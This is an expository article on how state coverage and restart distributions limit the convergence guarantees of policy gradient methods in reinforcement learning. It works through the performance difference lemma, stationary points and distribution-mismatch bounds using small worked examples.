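# How the coverage of sampled states limits what policy optimisation can guarantee in reinforcement learning

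## What does a policy optimisation method promise, and which states does it learn from?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make decisions that get as much reward as possible. Policy optimisation methods keep an explicit rule for acting, called the policy. They run the policy and shift it a little towards the actions that turned out better than its average. In the University of Washington lecture slides *Policy Gradient Methods, the NPG, CPI & TRPO*, Jamieson says that most of deep reinforcement learning uses methods of this kind, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

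An agent learning by trial and error gets information only about the states it visits. Any theorem guaranteeing a good final policy therefore has to rule out the case where a good policy would spend most of its time in states that training never reaches. Researchers call the extent to which training reaches the states that matter *coverage*.

### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$, which here lies between 0 and 1. The next state depends only on the current state and action. Agarwal, Jiang and Kakade (2019) give navigation as the simplest case in their textbook draft, *Reinforcement Learning*. The state is the agent's location, the actions are steps north, south, east or west, and the reward is 1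 on reaching the goal.

A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ to each action in each state. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35 of its face value. The *value* of a policy at a state is the expected discounted total from there on:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ \pi\Big].$$

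No reward exceeds 1, so no value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The *advantage* $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is how much better or worse this is than following $\pi$ from the start. The advantages at any state average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities, so the largest is never negative.

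We can work this out by hand in an example with two states, $s_0$ and $U$, and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$. At $s_0$, "stay" gives a reward of 0.1 and keeps the agent there, while "go" gives no reward and moves it to $U$. At $U$, "good" gives a reward of 1, "bad" gives none, and both keep the agent at $U$. The current policy chooses "stay" at $s_0$ and "bad" at $U$, so its value is $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ from $s_0$ and 0 from $U$. The best policy chooses "go" at $s_0$ and "good" at $U$, so its value is 10 from $U$ and $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ from $s_0$.

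| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Action value under the current policy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | stay | 0.1 | $s_0$ | 1 | 0 |
| $s_0$ | go | 0 | $U$ | 0 | −1 |
| $U$ | good | 1 | $U$ | 1 | 1 |
| $U$ | bad | 0 | $U$ | 0 | 0 |

"Good" has an advantage of only 1, although playing it for ever would be worth 10, because the action value assumes that the policy plays "good" once and then returns to "bad". "Go" has an advantage of −1, although the optimal policy takes it, because $U$ is worth nothing as long as the policy plays badly there. Data from $s_0$ alone therefore make leaving look worse than following the current policy.

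### Where a policy spends its time, and where it starts

The *visitation distribution* of a policy is the share of discounted time it spends in each state. Suppose the agent starts in a state drawn from a distribution $\rho$ and follows $\pi$, and let $p_t(s)$ be its probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$. Then

$$d^\pi_\rho(s) = (1-\gamma)\big(p_0(s)+\gamma\,p_1(s)+\gamma^2p_2(s)+\cdots\big),$$

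where the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. There is a more concrete way to think of it, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, use to draw samples. Run the policy and, at each step, stop with probability $1-\gamma$. The state in which the run stops is a draw from $d^\pi_\rho$. In the example the optimal policy's run stops at $s_0$ one time in ten and otherwise ends at $U$, so its visitation distribution, $d^*$, is $(0.1, 0.9)$. The current policy never leaves $s_0$, and its distribution is $(1, 0)$.

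Theorems in this area involve two starting distributions that are often confused. The *evaluation distribution* $\rho$ describes where the final policy starts when it is evaluated, and the policy's score is $V^\pi(\rho)$, the average of $V^\pi(s)$ over states drawn from $\rho$. The *restart distribution* $\mu$ describes where training episodes start. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) keeps the two separate throughout, with the algorithm optimising $V^\pi(\mu)$ and the theorem bounding the loss in $V^\pi(\rho)$. In the two-state example, $\rho$ always gives $s_0$. If $\mu$ were half $s_0$ and half $U$, then on average half of the training episodes would start in $U$, which the current policy never visits.

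Training on $V^\pi(\mu)$ and judging by $V^\pi(\rho)$ is harmless if the set of policies is unrestricted and $\mu$ gives every state some weight. By a classical theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus, a single policy is best from all states, so any policy that maximises $V^\pi(\mu)$ also maximises $V^\pi(\rho)$. Kakade and Langford warn that this can fail when the set is restricted. Suppose the method can choose only between two policies. One stays at $s_0$ and plays "good" at $U$, for values of 1 from $s_0$ and 10 from $U$. The other goes, and at $U$ tosses a fair coin between "good" and "bad", for values of 4.5 and 5. The staying policy wins by 5.5 to 4.75 under the half-and-half $\mu$, but loses by 1 to 4.5 from $s_0$, where the method is judged.

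### Three ways of getting states

Most commonly, the learner runs the current policy from the real start. Li (2025) calls this online reinforcement learning in the doctoral thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*. In each episode, the learner submits a policy and receives one run of it from the initial distribution. As Jamieson points out, a learner who cannot pick the start state has to take $\mu = \rho$. In the example, every state sampled under the current policy is $s_0$.

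A learner that can put the environment into states of its choosing can restart episodes from a chosen distribution $\mu$. Kakade and Langford introduced this assumption, and *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (Li, 2026) gives its current form, in which the learner may start any episode from either the real start or $\mu$ and then follow any policy. As Kakade and Langford acknowledged, having a restart distribution is a much stronger assumption than having one irreversible stream of experience. It is a little weaker than having a generative model, which returns a sampled next state for any state and action on request, and considerably weaker than knowing the transition probabilities.

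*Hybrid Reinforcement Learning from Offline Observation Alone* (Song, Bagnell and Singh, 2024) shows how much resets help a learner that also has a dataset of states without actions or rewards. If the learner can reset to any state, it can match the best policy that the data cover. But if it must begin each run at the real start, Song and colleagues found evidence that the same task is hard, unless the data could have come from one of the policies under consideration.

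Simulators make restarts easy, and some training methods use them. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) trains from a $\mu$ spread over states critical to the task, but still scores the policy from the task's own start. *Thinking Seeds* (2026) does something similar with language models, where a state is a partly written chain of reasoning. Training resumes from states that the model itself reached earlier, and the current model writes the continuation, so a restart deep in the chain leaves it fewer tokens to write. The paper's analysis includes a caveat that applies to every restart scheme, which is that the coverage of the restart distribution still determines whether the new objective is useful.

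In the third arrangement, offline learning, the learner has only a fixed set of records that were already collected, each giving a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The distribution behind these records is over actions as well as states, so offline learning requires more coverage than restarts do. If the log contains $U$ but only ever shows "bad" there, the learner finds out nothing about "good", whereas an agent restarted at $U$ can try it.

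Papers also differ in what they count as one sample. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts an episode, possibly a partial one, while Li's thesis counts a single record for offline data. Like much recent work, the thesis also replaces discounting with a fixed number of steps $H$, so an episode can contain up to $H$ records, and $\mu$ becomes a set of distributions, one for each step.

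### The performance difference lemma

Nearly every bound on the final gap starts from one identity, which Kakade and Langford proved in 2002. For any two policies $\pi'$ and $\pi$ and any starting distribution $\rho$,

$$V^{\pi'}(\rho) - V^{\pi}(\rho) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi'}_\rho(s)\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The states on the right-hand side are those that $\pi'$ visits, and the advantages are those of $\pi$. We can therefore compare the new policy with the old one by running $\pi'$, averaging $\pi$'s advantages for the actions $\pi'$ takes in the states it visits, and multiplying by $1/(1-\gamma)$.

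The proof is a telescoping sum. Run $\pi'$ from a state $s_0$ for steps $0$ to $m$, writing $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, and add up what each step yields when $V^\pi$ is the yardstick:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma^t\big[r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^{m+1}V^\pi(s_{m+1}) - V^\pi(s_0).$$

Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) writes out this finite version, in which the leftover term is at most $\gamma^{m+1}/(1-\gamma)$ because values are bounded. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that is under 0.0003 after a hundred steps. As $m$ grows, the leftover term goes to zero and the expected discounted rewards sum to $V^{\pi'}(s_0)$, so the right-hand side becomes $V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0)$. On the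 left, the expected bracket, given the state and action at step $t$, is the advantage $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - V^\pi(s_t)$. The gap from $s_0$ is therefore the expected discounted sum of advantages along the run of $\pi'$. Collecting the terms by state gives each state a total weight of $d^{\pi'}_{s_0}(s)/(1-\gamma)$, and averaging over $s_0$ drawn from $\rho$ finishes the proof.

In the example, let $\pi'$ be the optimal policy and $\pi$ the current one. The optimal policy spends 0.1 of its time at $s_0$, where its action "go" has advantage −1, and 0.9 at $U$, where "good" has advantage 1:

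$$10 \times \big(0.1\times(-1) + 0.9\times 1\big) = 8 = 9 - 1.$$

The calculation also works with the two policies swapped. Staying at $s_0$ for one step and then following the optimal policy is worth $0.1 + 0.9\times 9 = 8.2$, an advantage of −0.8. The current policy spends all its time at $s_0$, so its value differs from the optimal policy's by $10 \times (-0.8) = -8$.

The cancellation does not require $V^\pi$ to be the true value of a policy. *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) proves the identity with an arbitrary function of the state in place of $V^\pi$ and the expected bracket in place of the advantage. The identity therefore also applies to the estimated values that training algorithms use. The 2002 paper multiplies all values by $1-\gamma$. This scales both sides of the formula equally, so the formula looks the same, but the gap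 in the example becomes 0.8 instead of 8.

If $\pi'$ is optimal, the weights in the lemma come from $d^*$, which is unknown during training. The data come instead from the current policy or from $\mu$. Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch, and the usual way to account for it is a ratio between the two distributions.

### What counts as a guarantee

An optimality guarantee is an upper bound $\varepsilon$ on $V^*(\rho) - V^\pi(\rho)$, the gap between the best value and the value of the policy the method returns after a stated, finite number of updates or samples. In the example, a guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ requires a value of at least 8.5 from $s_0$. The current policy meets the bound only if $\varepsilon$ is 8 or more, which guarantees almost nothing.

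Kakade and Langford asked what level of performance a method reaches after a reasonable number of updates, and deliberately left out the quality of the policy in the limit. Agarwal and colleagues' results for exact gradients, with one parameter for every state and action, show the difference. For plain gradient ascent on softmax policies (action probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the parameters), they prove that the value converges to the optimum, but they don't bound the number of steps. When they add a penalty that keeps every action probability away from zero, they prove a bound that is polynomial in the number of states and actions, $1/(1-\gamma)$, $1/\varepsilon$ and a measure of coverage.

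When the learner has samples instead of exact gradients, its result depends on chance, so the guarantee is "probably approximately correct". With probability at least $1-\delta$, the value of the returned policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the value of the best policy in a given class $\Pi$, though that policy may itself be poor.

Some guarantees need no coverage assumption. A learner can run every policy in $\Pi$ about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, up to logarithmic factors, and keep the best. It can also act uniformly at random for all $H$ steps and judge each policy by the runs whose actions match its choices, which takes on the order of $A^H\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $A$ is the number of actions. With two actions and fifty steps, $A^H$ is about $10^{15}$. Li's thesis gives a matching lower bound. In the worst case, no algorithm can do better than the smallest of $A^H$, $|\Pi|$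 and the number of states times $A$, divided by $\varepsilon^2$, even with a generative model. The two-state example is easy by that standard, since two states times two actions is four, and an algorithm that tried everything would soon find "good". In large problems, where all three numbers are enormous, a useful bound on the number of samples requires an extra assumption about the environment, the policy class or the states the learner can sample.

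## Why can training stop at a poor policy when good states are never sampled?

Policy gradient methods change a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the training objective, $V^\pi(\mu)$, fastest. In the simplest case the parameters are the action probabilities themselves, which researchers call the direct parameterisation. The slope of the objective in each probability is then

$$\frac{\partial V^\pi(\mu)}{\partial \pi(a\mid s)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d^\pi_\mu(s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

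The factor $d^\pi_\mu(s)$ is the current policy's visitation distribution for training episodes that start from $\mu$. Where it is zero, the slope is zero for every action, no matter how good the action is. According to Kakade and Langford, the fundamental problem with policy gradients is that improving the policy at unlikely states hardly changes the objective, even when near-optimal reward requires those improvements.

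The performance difference lemma expresses the gain from a new policy as the old policy's advantages weighted by the new policy's visits. If the two policies differ by a small amount $\delta$, the gain in advantage at each state and the shift in visits are both of order $\delta$. Their product is of order $\delta^2$ and doesn't affect the gradient, so the gradient weights states by the old policy's visits. A change that improves return only if the agent both reaches new states and acts well in them therefore adds nothing to the gradient.

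### A stationary point eight short of the optimum

In the two-state example, let $p$ be the probability of "go" at $s_0$ and $q$ the probability of "good" at $U$, and let every training episode start at $s_0$. The value from $s_0$ is

$$V(p,q) = \frac{0.1(1-p) + 9pq}{0.1 + 0.9p}.$$

At the current policy, $p = q = 0$, the value is 1. The slope in $p$ is −10, because "go" has an advantage of −1 and the agent spends all its time at $s_0$. The slope in $q$ is 0, because the agent spends no time at $U$. Since $p$ cannot fall below zero and changing $q$ makes no difference, no small permitted change improves the objective. The policy is therefore an exact stationary point, although the optimal value is 9. This calculation involves no sampling error.

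The two improvements depend on each other. "Go" is worth $9q$ and staying is worth 1, so "go" is better only when $q$ exceeds 1/9, but increasing $q$ raises the value only if $p$ is positive. Small increases in both still reduce the value from 1 to 0.917 at $p = q = 0.01$, while a larger joint increase to $p = q = 0.5$ raises it to 4.18.

DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, trace this to the policy drawing its action afresh at each step. If a policy takes a new action with a small probability $\delta$, a run that uses the action $m$ times has a probability of at most $\delta^m$, so only runs that use it once affect the first derivative. They instead draw a complete rule for acting and follow it for $k$ steps before returning to the current policy. In the example, following "go, then good" for two steps earns 0.9, which is less than the 1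 from staying. Following it for three steps earns $0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$, which restores a direction of improvement. DeWeese and Qu developed the method for restricted policy classes, but they also show that poor exploration creates suboptimal stationary points when the agent observes the full state, and that the $k$-step method can escape them.

Training can also stop at a poor policy in longer problems. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, describe a row of states in which the agent starts at the left end and can move left or right. Each period costs 1 at the left end, 0 at the right end and 2 anywhere between. When the horizon is long enough, the best policy always moves right. A policy that always moves left never leaves the first state, so the gradient is zero at all the others, and at the first state one step to the right only raises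 the cost. The policy is therefore a local optimum. Bhandari and Russo included the example because earlier work had shown poor policies with small gradients, but none that lacked an improving direction. Their policy class contains every policy, so the problem is not caused by a restricted class.

### What a one per cent restart weight does

Now suppose one training episode in a hundred starts at $U$, so that $\mu = (0.99, 0.01)$. The current policy stays wherever it starts, so its visitation distribution is also $(0.99, 0.01)$. The slope in $q$ becomes $10 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 0.1$. The slope for "go" is still negative, at −9.9, but $q$ can now rise without $p$ rising first.

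Agarwal and colleagues analyse projected gradient ascent, which takes a gradient step and then returns to the nearest valid set of probabilities. Their step size is $(1-\gamma)^3/(2\gamma A)$, where $A$ is the number of actions, which is 1/3600 here. Each step then raises $q$ by 1/72,000, so $q$ reaches 1/9 after 8,000 steps. From there the slope in $p$ is positive and both probabilities rise towards 1. If half of the episodes start at $U$, $q$ reaches 1/9 after 160 steps. In general it takes $80/w$ steps, where $w$ is the restart weight, and $q$ never reaches 1/9 when $w = 0$.

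### When learning in one place starves another

Most implementations use softmax policies. With one parameter $\theta_{s,a}$ for each state and action, the slope of the objective in that parameter works out as

$$\frac{d^\pi_\mu(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so training cannot reach the corner $p = q = 0$, but it can come very close. Kakade and Langford followed the exact gradient, in the limit of tiny steps, on a problem with two states, $i$ and $j$. The initial policy spends 0.8 of its time in $i$ and 0.2 in $j$. Learning at $i$ favours the action that stays there, which reduces visits to $j$ and so slows learning at $j$. The share of time in $j$ falls from 0.2 to as little as $10^{-7}$, and the average reward stays flat at 1 for a stretch that they plot in units of ten million.

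The running example behaves the same way under softmax, and here the plateau can be worked out. For small $p$ and tiny steps, with episodes starting only at $s_0$,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx -20\,p^2(1-9q), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} \approx 180\,p\,q^2(1-q)^2.$$

Both speeds shrink with $p$, but the first shrinks faster, so $q$ always reaches 1/9 eventually and $p$ then starts to rise. Before that, $p$ can become very small. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that if $p$ and $q$ both start at 0.01, $p$ drops to about four in a million. At $(1-\gamma)^3/8$, the largest step size in Agarwal and colleagues' softmax theorem, the recovery takes a few hundred million updates. If $q$ starts at 0.001 instead, $p$ falls by a factor of roughly $10^{46}$ before it rises, and the recovery takes more updates than any computer could run.

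Projected gradient ascent directly on the probabilities does worse from the same starting point. The slope in $p$ stays near −10 as $p$ shrinks, so $p$ reaches exactly zero while $q$ is still about 0.0105, and training stops there permanently.

### A tiny gradient and a zero estimate

The gradients so far have been exact, but a learner has to estimate them from runs, which adds another way to fail. Kakade and Langford's other example is a chain of $n$ states in which two actions move the agent left, one moves it right, and the goal is at the right end. Under a policy that picks actions at random, advancing from the first state takes three steps on average. Advancing from any later state takes three steps plus twice the time needed at the state before, because two moves in three go backwards. The times are 3, 9, 21, 45 and so on, which add up to $3(2^n - n - 1)$. For $n = 50$ that is more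 than $10^{15}$ steps, so a simulator running a million steps a second would need about a century to reach the goal once.

Until the agent reaches the goal, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. Kakade and Langford point out that zero is a fairly accurate estimate of the gradient's size, since the true gradient is tiny, but it doesn't give the direction the update needs. They also considered importance sampling, which collects data with a different policy and reweights it to match the current one, but rejected it for this kind of problem because the weights would have to be exponentially large.

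Agarwal and colleagues proved that the method can still fail on such a chain when its gradients are exact. Their Proposition 4.1 uses a chain of $H+2$ states with four actions and $\gamma = H/(H+1)$. The only reward is 1, for taking the first action in the last state. Suppose the policy gives every action some probability, but gives the first action less than 1/4 in every state. Then the norm of the $k$-th derivative of the value is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$ for every $k$ up to $H/(40\log 2H) - 1$, while the policy's value is at least $(H+1)/8 - (H+1)^2/3^H$ below the optimum. Some optimisation methods use curvature to escape flat regions, but the bounds on the higher derivatives show that the curvature is negligible here too.

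The constants are loose, so the range of $k$ includes the first derivative only when $H$ is at least about 560, where the bound is around $10^{-67}$ and the gap is at least 70. Shorter chains are easy to solve directly, and the table gives results for the policy that picks each of the four actions with probability 1/4. One action moves the agent forward one state, and the other three move it back one state, or leave it in place at the first state. Episodes start at the first state and end with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step.

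| | $H = 10$ | $H = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best value | 3.86 | 7.54 |
| Value of the random policy | $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5.3 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| Largest slope at any state, for moving probability from a backward action to the forward one | $9.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Episodes needed, on average, for one to reach the last state | 240,000 | 8.6 billion |

At $H = 10$ the exact gradient points in the right direction in all twelve states, but a learner using it would still barely change its policy. One step of projected gradient ascent at Agarwal and colleagues' step size changes each probability by less than one part in a billion. A learner that estimates the gradient from samples is usually worse off. There is a 96 per cent chance that no episode in a batch of 10,000 reaches the last state, in which case every reward is zero and so is the estimated gradient. Larger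 batches would make a zero estimate less likely, but the steps would still be tiny. Agarwal and colleagues add that numerical instability is likely even with exact formulas.

Any stopping rule based on the size of the gradient would accept the random policy here. This is consistent with the theorem that a small gradient implies a small gap, because its bound on the gap multiplies the gradient by a ratio of state distributions, and in this chain that ratio is at least of order $4^H$.

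Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, tested the effect with exact action values on a chain where the agent can leave at any state for a small immediate reward or carry on to a reward of 1 at the end. Leaving at the first state is worth a fraction $\beta$ of carrying on to the end. Updates weighted by the current policy's own visits failed on a chain of 15 states even when leaving at the first state was worth only a tenth as much ($\beta = 0.1$). An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for acting randomly, did not help these updates reach the best policy. When training spread half of the update weight evenly over all states, it converged quickly on a chain of 25 states with $\beta = 0.95$.

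### Other algorithms solve the same chains

Agarwal and colleagues limit their hardness result to methods that search for a policy with a small gradient; it does not apply to learning in general. Algorithms designed to explore, starting with E³ (Kearns and Singh, 2002) and R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2003), solve the chain with a number of samples polynomial in its length. R-MAX assumes that any action it has not tried often enough gives the maximum reward, and plans accordingly. In the chain it tries the forward action at the first state, then heads for the second state, where an action is still untried, and so on to the end. A random policy needs exponentially many samples because most of its moves undo its progress.

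### Does the restart distribution have to cover every state?

Agarwal and colleagues proved that softmax gradient ascent reaches the optimum, assuming that $\mu$ gives every state some weight. They left open whether it still converges when $\mu$ misses some states, and worried that it might not, because the factor $d^\pi_\mu(s)$ in effect shrinks the learning rate at state $s$.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gave a first answer with a problem in which every action leaves the agent where it is. If $\mu$ misses a state, the gradient there is always zero, so the policy at that state never improves. The resulting bad policy is also an attractor, so gradient ascent that starts close enough to it converges to it. The example is limited because the agent can never reach the missed state from $\mu$. The policy is therefore already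 the best possible for episodes that start from $\mu$, and it loses value only if the evaluation distribution $\rho$ includes the missed state. The paper left open the case of unichain problems, in which each policy eventually settles into a single set of states wherever it starts.

Laroche and Tachet des Combes found a sharper condition. They replace $d^\pi_\mu(s)$ in the update with any weights $d_t(s)$, which may change from one step $t$ to the next, and write $\eta_t$ for the step size. With exact action values, they prove that convergence to the optimum is guaranteed if and only if

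$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\eta_t\,d_t(s) = \infty \quad\text{for every state } s.$$

The proof that this condition is sufficient is by contradiction. The values never decrease and are bounded above, so they converge. If some action at $s$ still had a positive advantage in the limit, each update would improve the policy at $s$ by at least a fixed multiple of $\eta_t d_t(s)$. These weights have an infinite sum, so the total improvement would be infinite, which contradicts the bound. The condition is also necessary, because if the weights at a state have a finite sum, the rewards can be chosen with differences so small that all the updates together cannot correct the policy there.

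They conclude that without start coverage, convergence fails for Markov decision processes in general, though it may hold for some class larger than the one with full coverage. The two-state example belongs to that larger class under softmax. There, $\mu$ misses $U$, but the visits to $U$ shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, and the policy recovers. Their argument that coverage is necessary also doesn't fully settle the case of plain gradient ascent, because it fixes the weights before choosing the rewards, whereas in plain gradient ascent the weights depend on the rewards through the policy. The clearest counterexample is still the one in which the agent cannot reach the missed state.

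Even when training is guaranteed to converge in the limit, it may take too long to be practical. Laroche and Tachet des Combes found in their experiments that meeting the condition did not always prevent this, and they recommend keeping the average weight at every state above a fixed level. Softmax gradient ascent can also be extremely slow even when $\mu$ covers every state, as the survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes.

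The assumption that training can start in any state has been harder to drop for learners that work from samples. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with REINFORCE* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proved global convergence for REINFORCE, the classic algorithm that estimates the gradient from complete runs, but assumed a starting distribution that gives every state positive probability and listed removing this assumption as an open problem. *Global Optimality and Finite Sample Analysis of Softmax Off-Policy Actor Critic* (Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2021) removed it for a different algorithm, which collects data with a separate behaviour policy and learns the action values as it goes. Its updates use the states that the behaviour policy visits, without correcting for how often the learned policy would visit them, so they no longer follow the gradient of any stated objective.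 The proof still relies on coverage, but the behaviour policy provides it and has to keep returning to every state.

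## How does a ratio of state distributions turn a small gradient into a guarantee?

A small gradient means that the current policy has little left to gain, to first order, at the states it visits. An optimality guarantee must bound the possible gain at the states an optimal policy would visit. Agarwal and colleagues connect the two through *gradient domination*, a property under which the gap to the best value is at most a constant times some measure of the gradient. If the constant is finite, every stationary point is optimal. In reinforcement learning, the constant is a ratio of state distributions.

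### The lemma and its proof

Let $d^*$ again be the visitation distribution of an optimal policy started from $\rho$. With the direct parameterisation, define

$$G(\pi) = \max_{\bar\pi}\sum_{s,a}\big(\bar\pi(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\frac{\partial V^\pi(\mu)}{\partial\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

This is the fastest rate at which the training objective can rise when $\pi$ starts to move in a straight line towards some other policy $\bar\pi$. It is zero exactly when $\pi$ is a stationary point. The lemma gives two bounds:

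$$V^*(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)\;\le\;\max_s\frac{d^*(s)}{d^\pi_\mu(s)}\;G(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s\frac{d^*(s)}{\mu(s)}\;G(\pi).$$

Agarwal and colleagues call the ratio in the last expression the *distribution mismatch coefficient*, which we write as $D$. It is at least 1, because $d^*$ and $\mu$ each sum to 1, and it equals 1 only when $\mu = d^*$.

The proof begins with the performance difference lemma, applied to an optimal policy $\pi^*$ and the current policy:

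$$V^*(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^*(s)\sum_a\pi^*(a\mid s)A^\pi(s,a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^*(s)\max_a A^\pi(s,a).$$

The inequality holds because an average over actions cannot exceed the maximum. Next, multiply and divide each term by $d^\pi_\mu(s)$, and replace every ratio by the largest one:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s \frac{d^*(s)}{d^\pi_\mu(s)}\,d^\pi_\mu(s)\max_a A^\pi(s,a)\;\le\;\max_s\frac{d^*(s)}{d^\pi_\mu(s)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi_\mu(s)\max_a A^\pi(s,a).$$

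The step that introduces the largest ratio is valid only because the sum uses the maximum advantage over actions at each state. This maximum is never negative, so raising its weight cannot lower the sum. The advantage of the optimal policy's own action can be negative, as it is for "go" in the two-state example, and raising the weight on a negative term lowers the sum. If one per cent of the episodes start at $U$, the largest ratio is $0.9/0.01 = 90$, and without the maximum the formula would give $10\times 90\times(-0.99+0.01) = -882$ as an upper bound on a gap of 8.

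It remains to show that the last sum, divided by $1-\gamma$, is $G(\pi)$. The best $\bar\pi$ puts all its probability on the action with the largest advantage at each state. Subtracting $\pi$ from $\bar\pi$ leaves the sum unchanged, since the advantages average to zero under $\pi$. Replacing $A^\pi$ by $Q^\pi$ also leaves it unchanged, since they differ by $V^\pi(s)$, which is the same for every action, and the differences $\bar\pi-\pi$ sum to zero at each state. This leaves the formula for the gradient, which proves the first bound. The second follows because a run is in its starting state at step zero, so $d^\pi_\mu(s)\ge(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$ for every policy.

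For the example's current policy with the one per cent restart weight, $G$ is the slope in the probability of "good" at $U$, which is 0.1. The first bound on the gap is therefore $90\times0.1=9$, while the true gap is 8. The difference comes entirely from the maximum over actions, which counted the optimal policy's action at $s_0$ as worth 0 instead of −1. The second bound is 90, which is useless because no value exceeds 10. If every episode starts at $s_0$, $G$ is zero and the ratio is infinite, so the lemma gives no bound.

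The first bound can be useful even when $\mu$ misses a state, provided the policy visits that state. Suppose all episodes start at $s_0$ and the policy chooses each of its two actions with equal probability in both states. It spends 0.82 of its time at $U$, so the largest ratio is 1.1 and the bound is 5.14, compared with a true gap of 4.82. But $D$ is still infinite, and nothing in the lemma prevents later updates from moving the policy away from $U$ again. A guarantee for a whole training run has to hold for every policy that training might produce, which is why theorems usually use the ratio to $\mu$.

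A more direct bound on the gap uses the *remaining advantage* $\varepsilon_\mu$, the average of $\max_a A^\pi(s,a)$ over states drawn from $\mu$. Comparing $d^*$ with $\mu$ in the second line of the proof bounds the gap by $D\,\varepsilon_\mu/(1-\gamma)$. In the example, this is 9 instead of 90. Scherrer and Geist (2014) derived a bound of this kind in *Local Policy Search in a Convex Space and Conservative Policy Iteration* and pointed out that it is smaller by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. At the time, they did not know an efficient algorithm that makes $\varepsilon_\mu$ small directly. A small gradient makes it small indirectly, since $\varepsilon_\mu$ is at most $G(\pi)$.

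### How many steps the lemma buys

For projected gradient ascent, Agarwal and colleagues proved that at least one of the first $T$ policies is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under $\rho$ whenever

$$T>\frac{64\,\gamma\,|S||A|\,D^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The guarantee is for the best policy along the way, so the learner has to evaluate the policies it passes through. Agarwal and colleagues don't see this as a serious cost, because the runs that a learner collects to estimate gradients can also serve to estimate values.

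The slope of the objective changes by at most $2\gamma|A|/(1-\gamma)^3$ per unit of distance between policies, and the total improvement available is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. A standard result on gradient ascent then gives, after $T$ steps, a policy at which the slope in every permitted direction is at most of order $\sqrt{|A|/((1-\gamma)^4T)}$. Two policies can be up to $\sqrt{2|S|}$ apart, and the lemma multiplies by $D/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound on the gap is of order $D\sqrt{|S||A|}/\big((1-\gamma)^3\sqrt T\big)$. Solving for $T$ squares every factor, so the number of steps needed to guarantee a given gap grows as $D^2$.

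The table below compares the theorem with the actual updates in the two-state example, with $\varepsilon=0.1$. The last column comes from following the exact updates, starting from the policy that stays and plays "bad".

| Share of episodes starting at $U$ | $D$ | Steps the theorem requires | Steps actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | $1.9\times10^{14}$ | about 11,000 |
| 50% | 1.8 | $7.5\times10^{10}$ | about 5,500 |

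These worst-case bounds must hold for every environment with the same $|S|$, $|A|$, $\gamma$ and $D$, so they are very loose for an easy one. Raising the restart weight from one per cent to a half cuts the bound by a factor of 2,500 but only halves the true number of steps. The bound is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting training time.

Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved a tighter bound for the same algorithm. It replaces $1/\varepsilon^2$ with $1/\varepsilon$ and $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$ with $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$, but keeps the factor $D^2$. In the example, the new bound is smaller by a factor of 100, ignoring constants.

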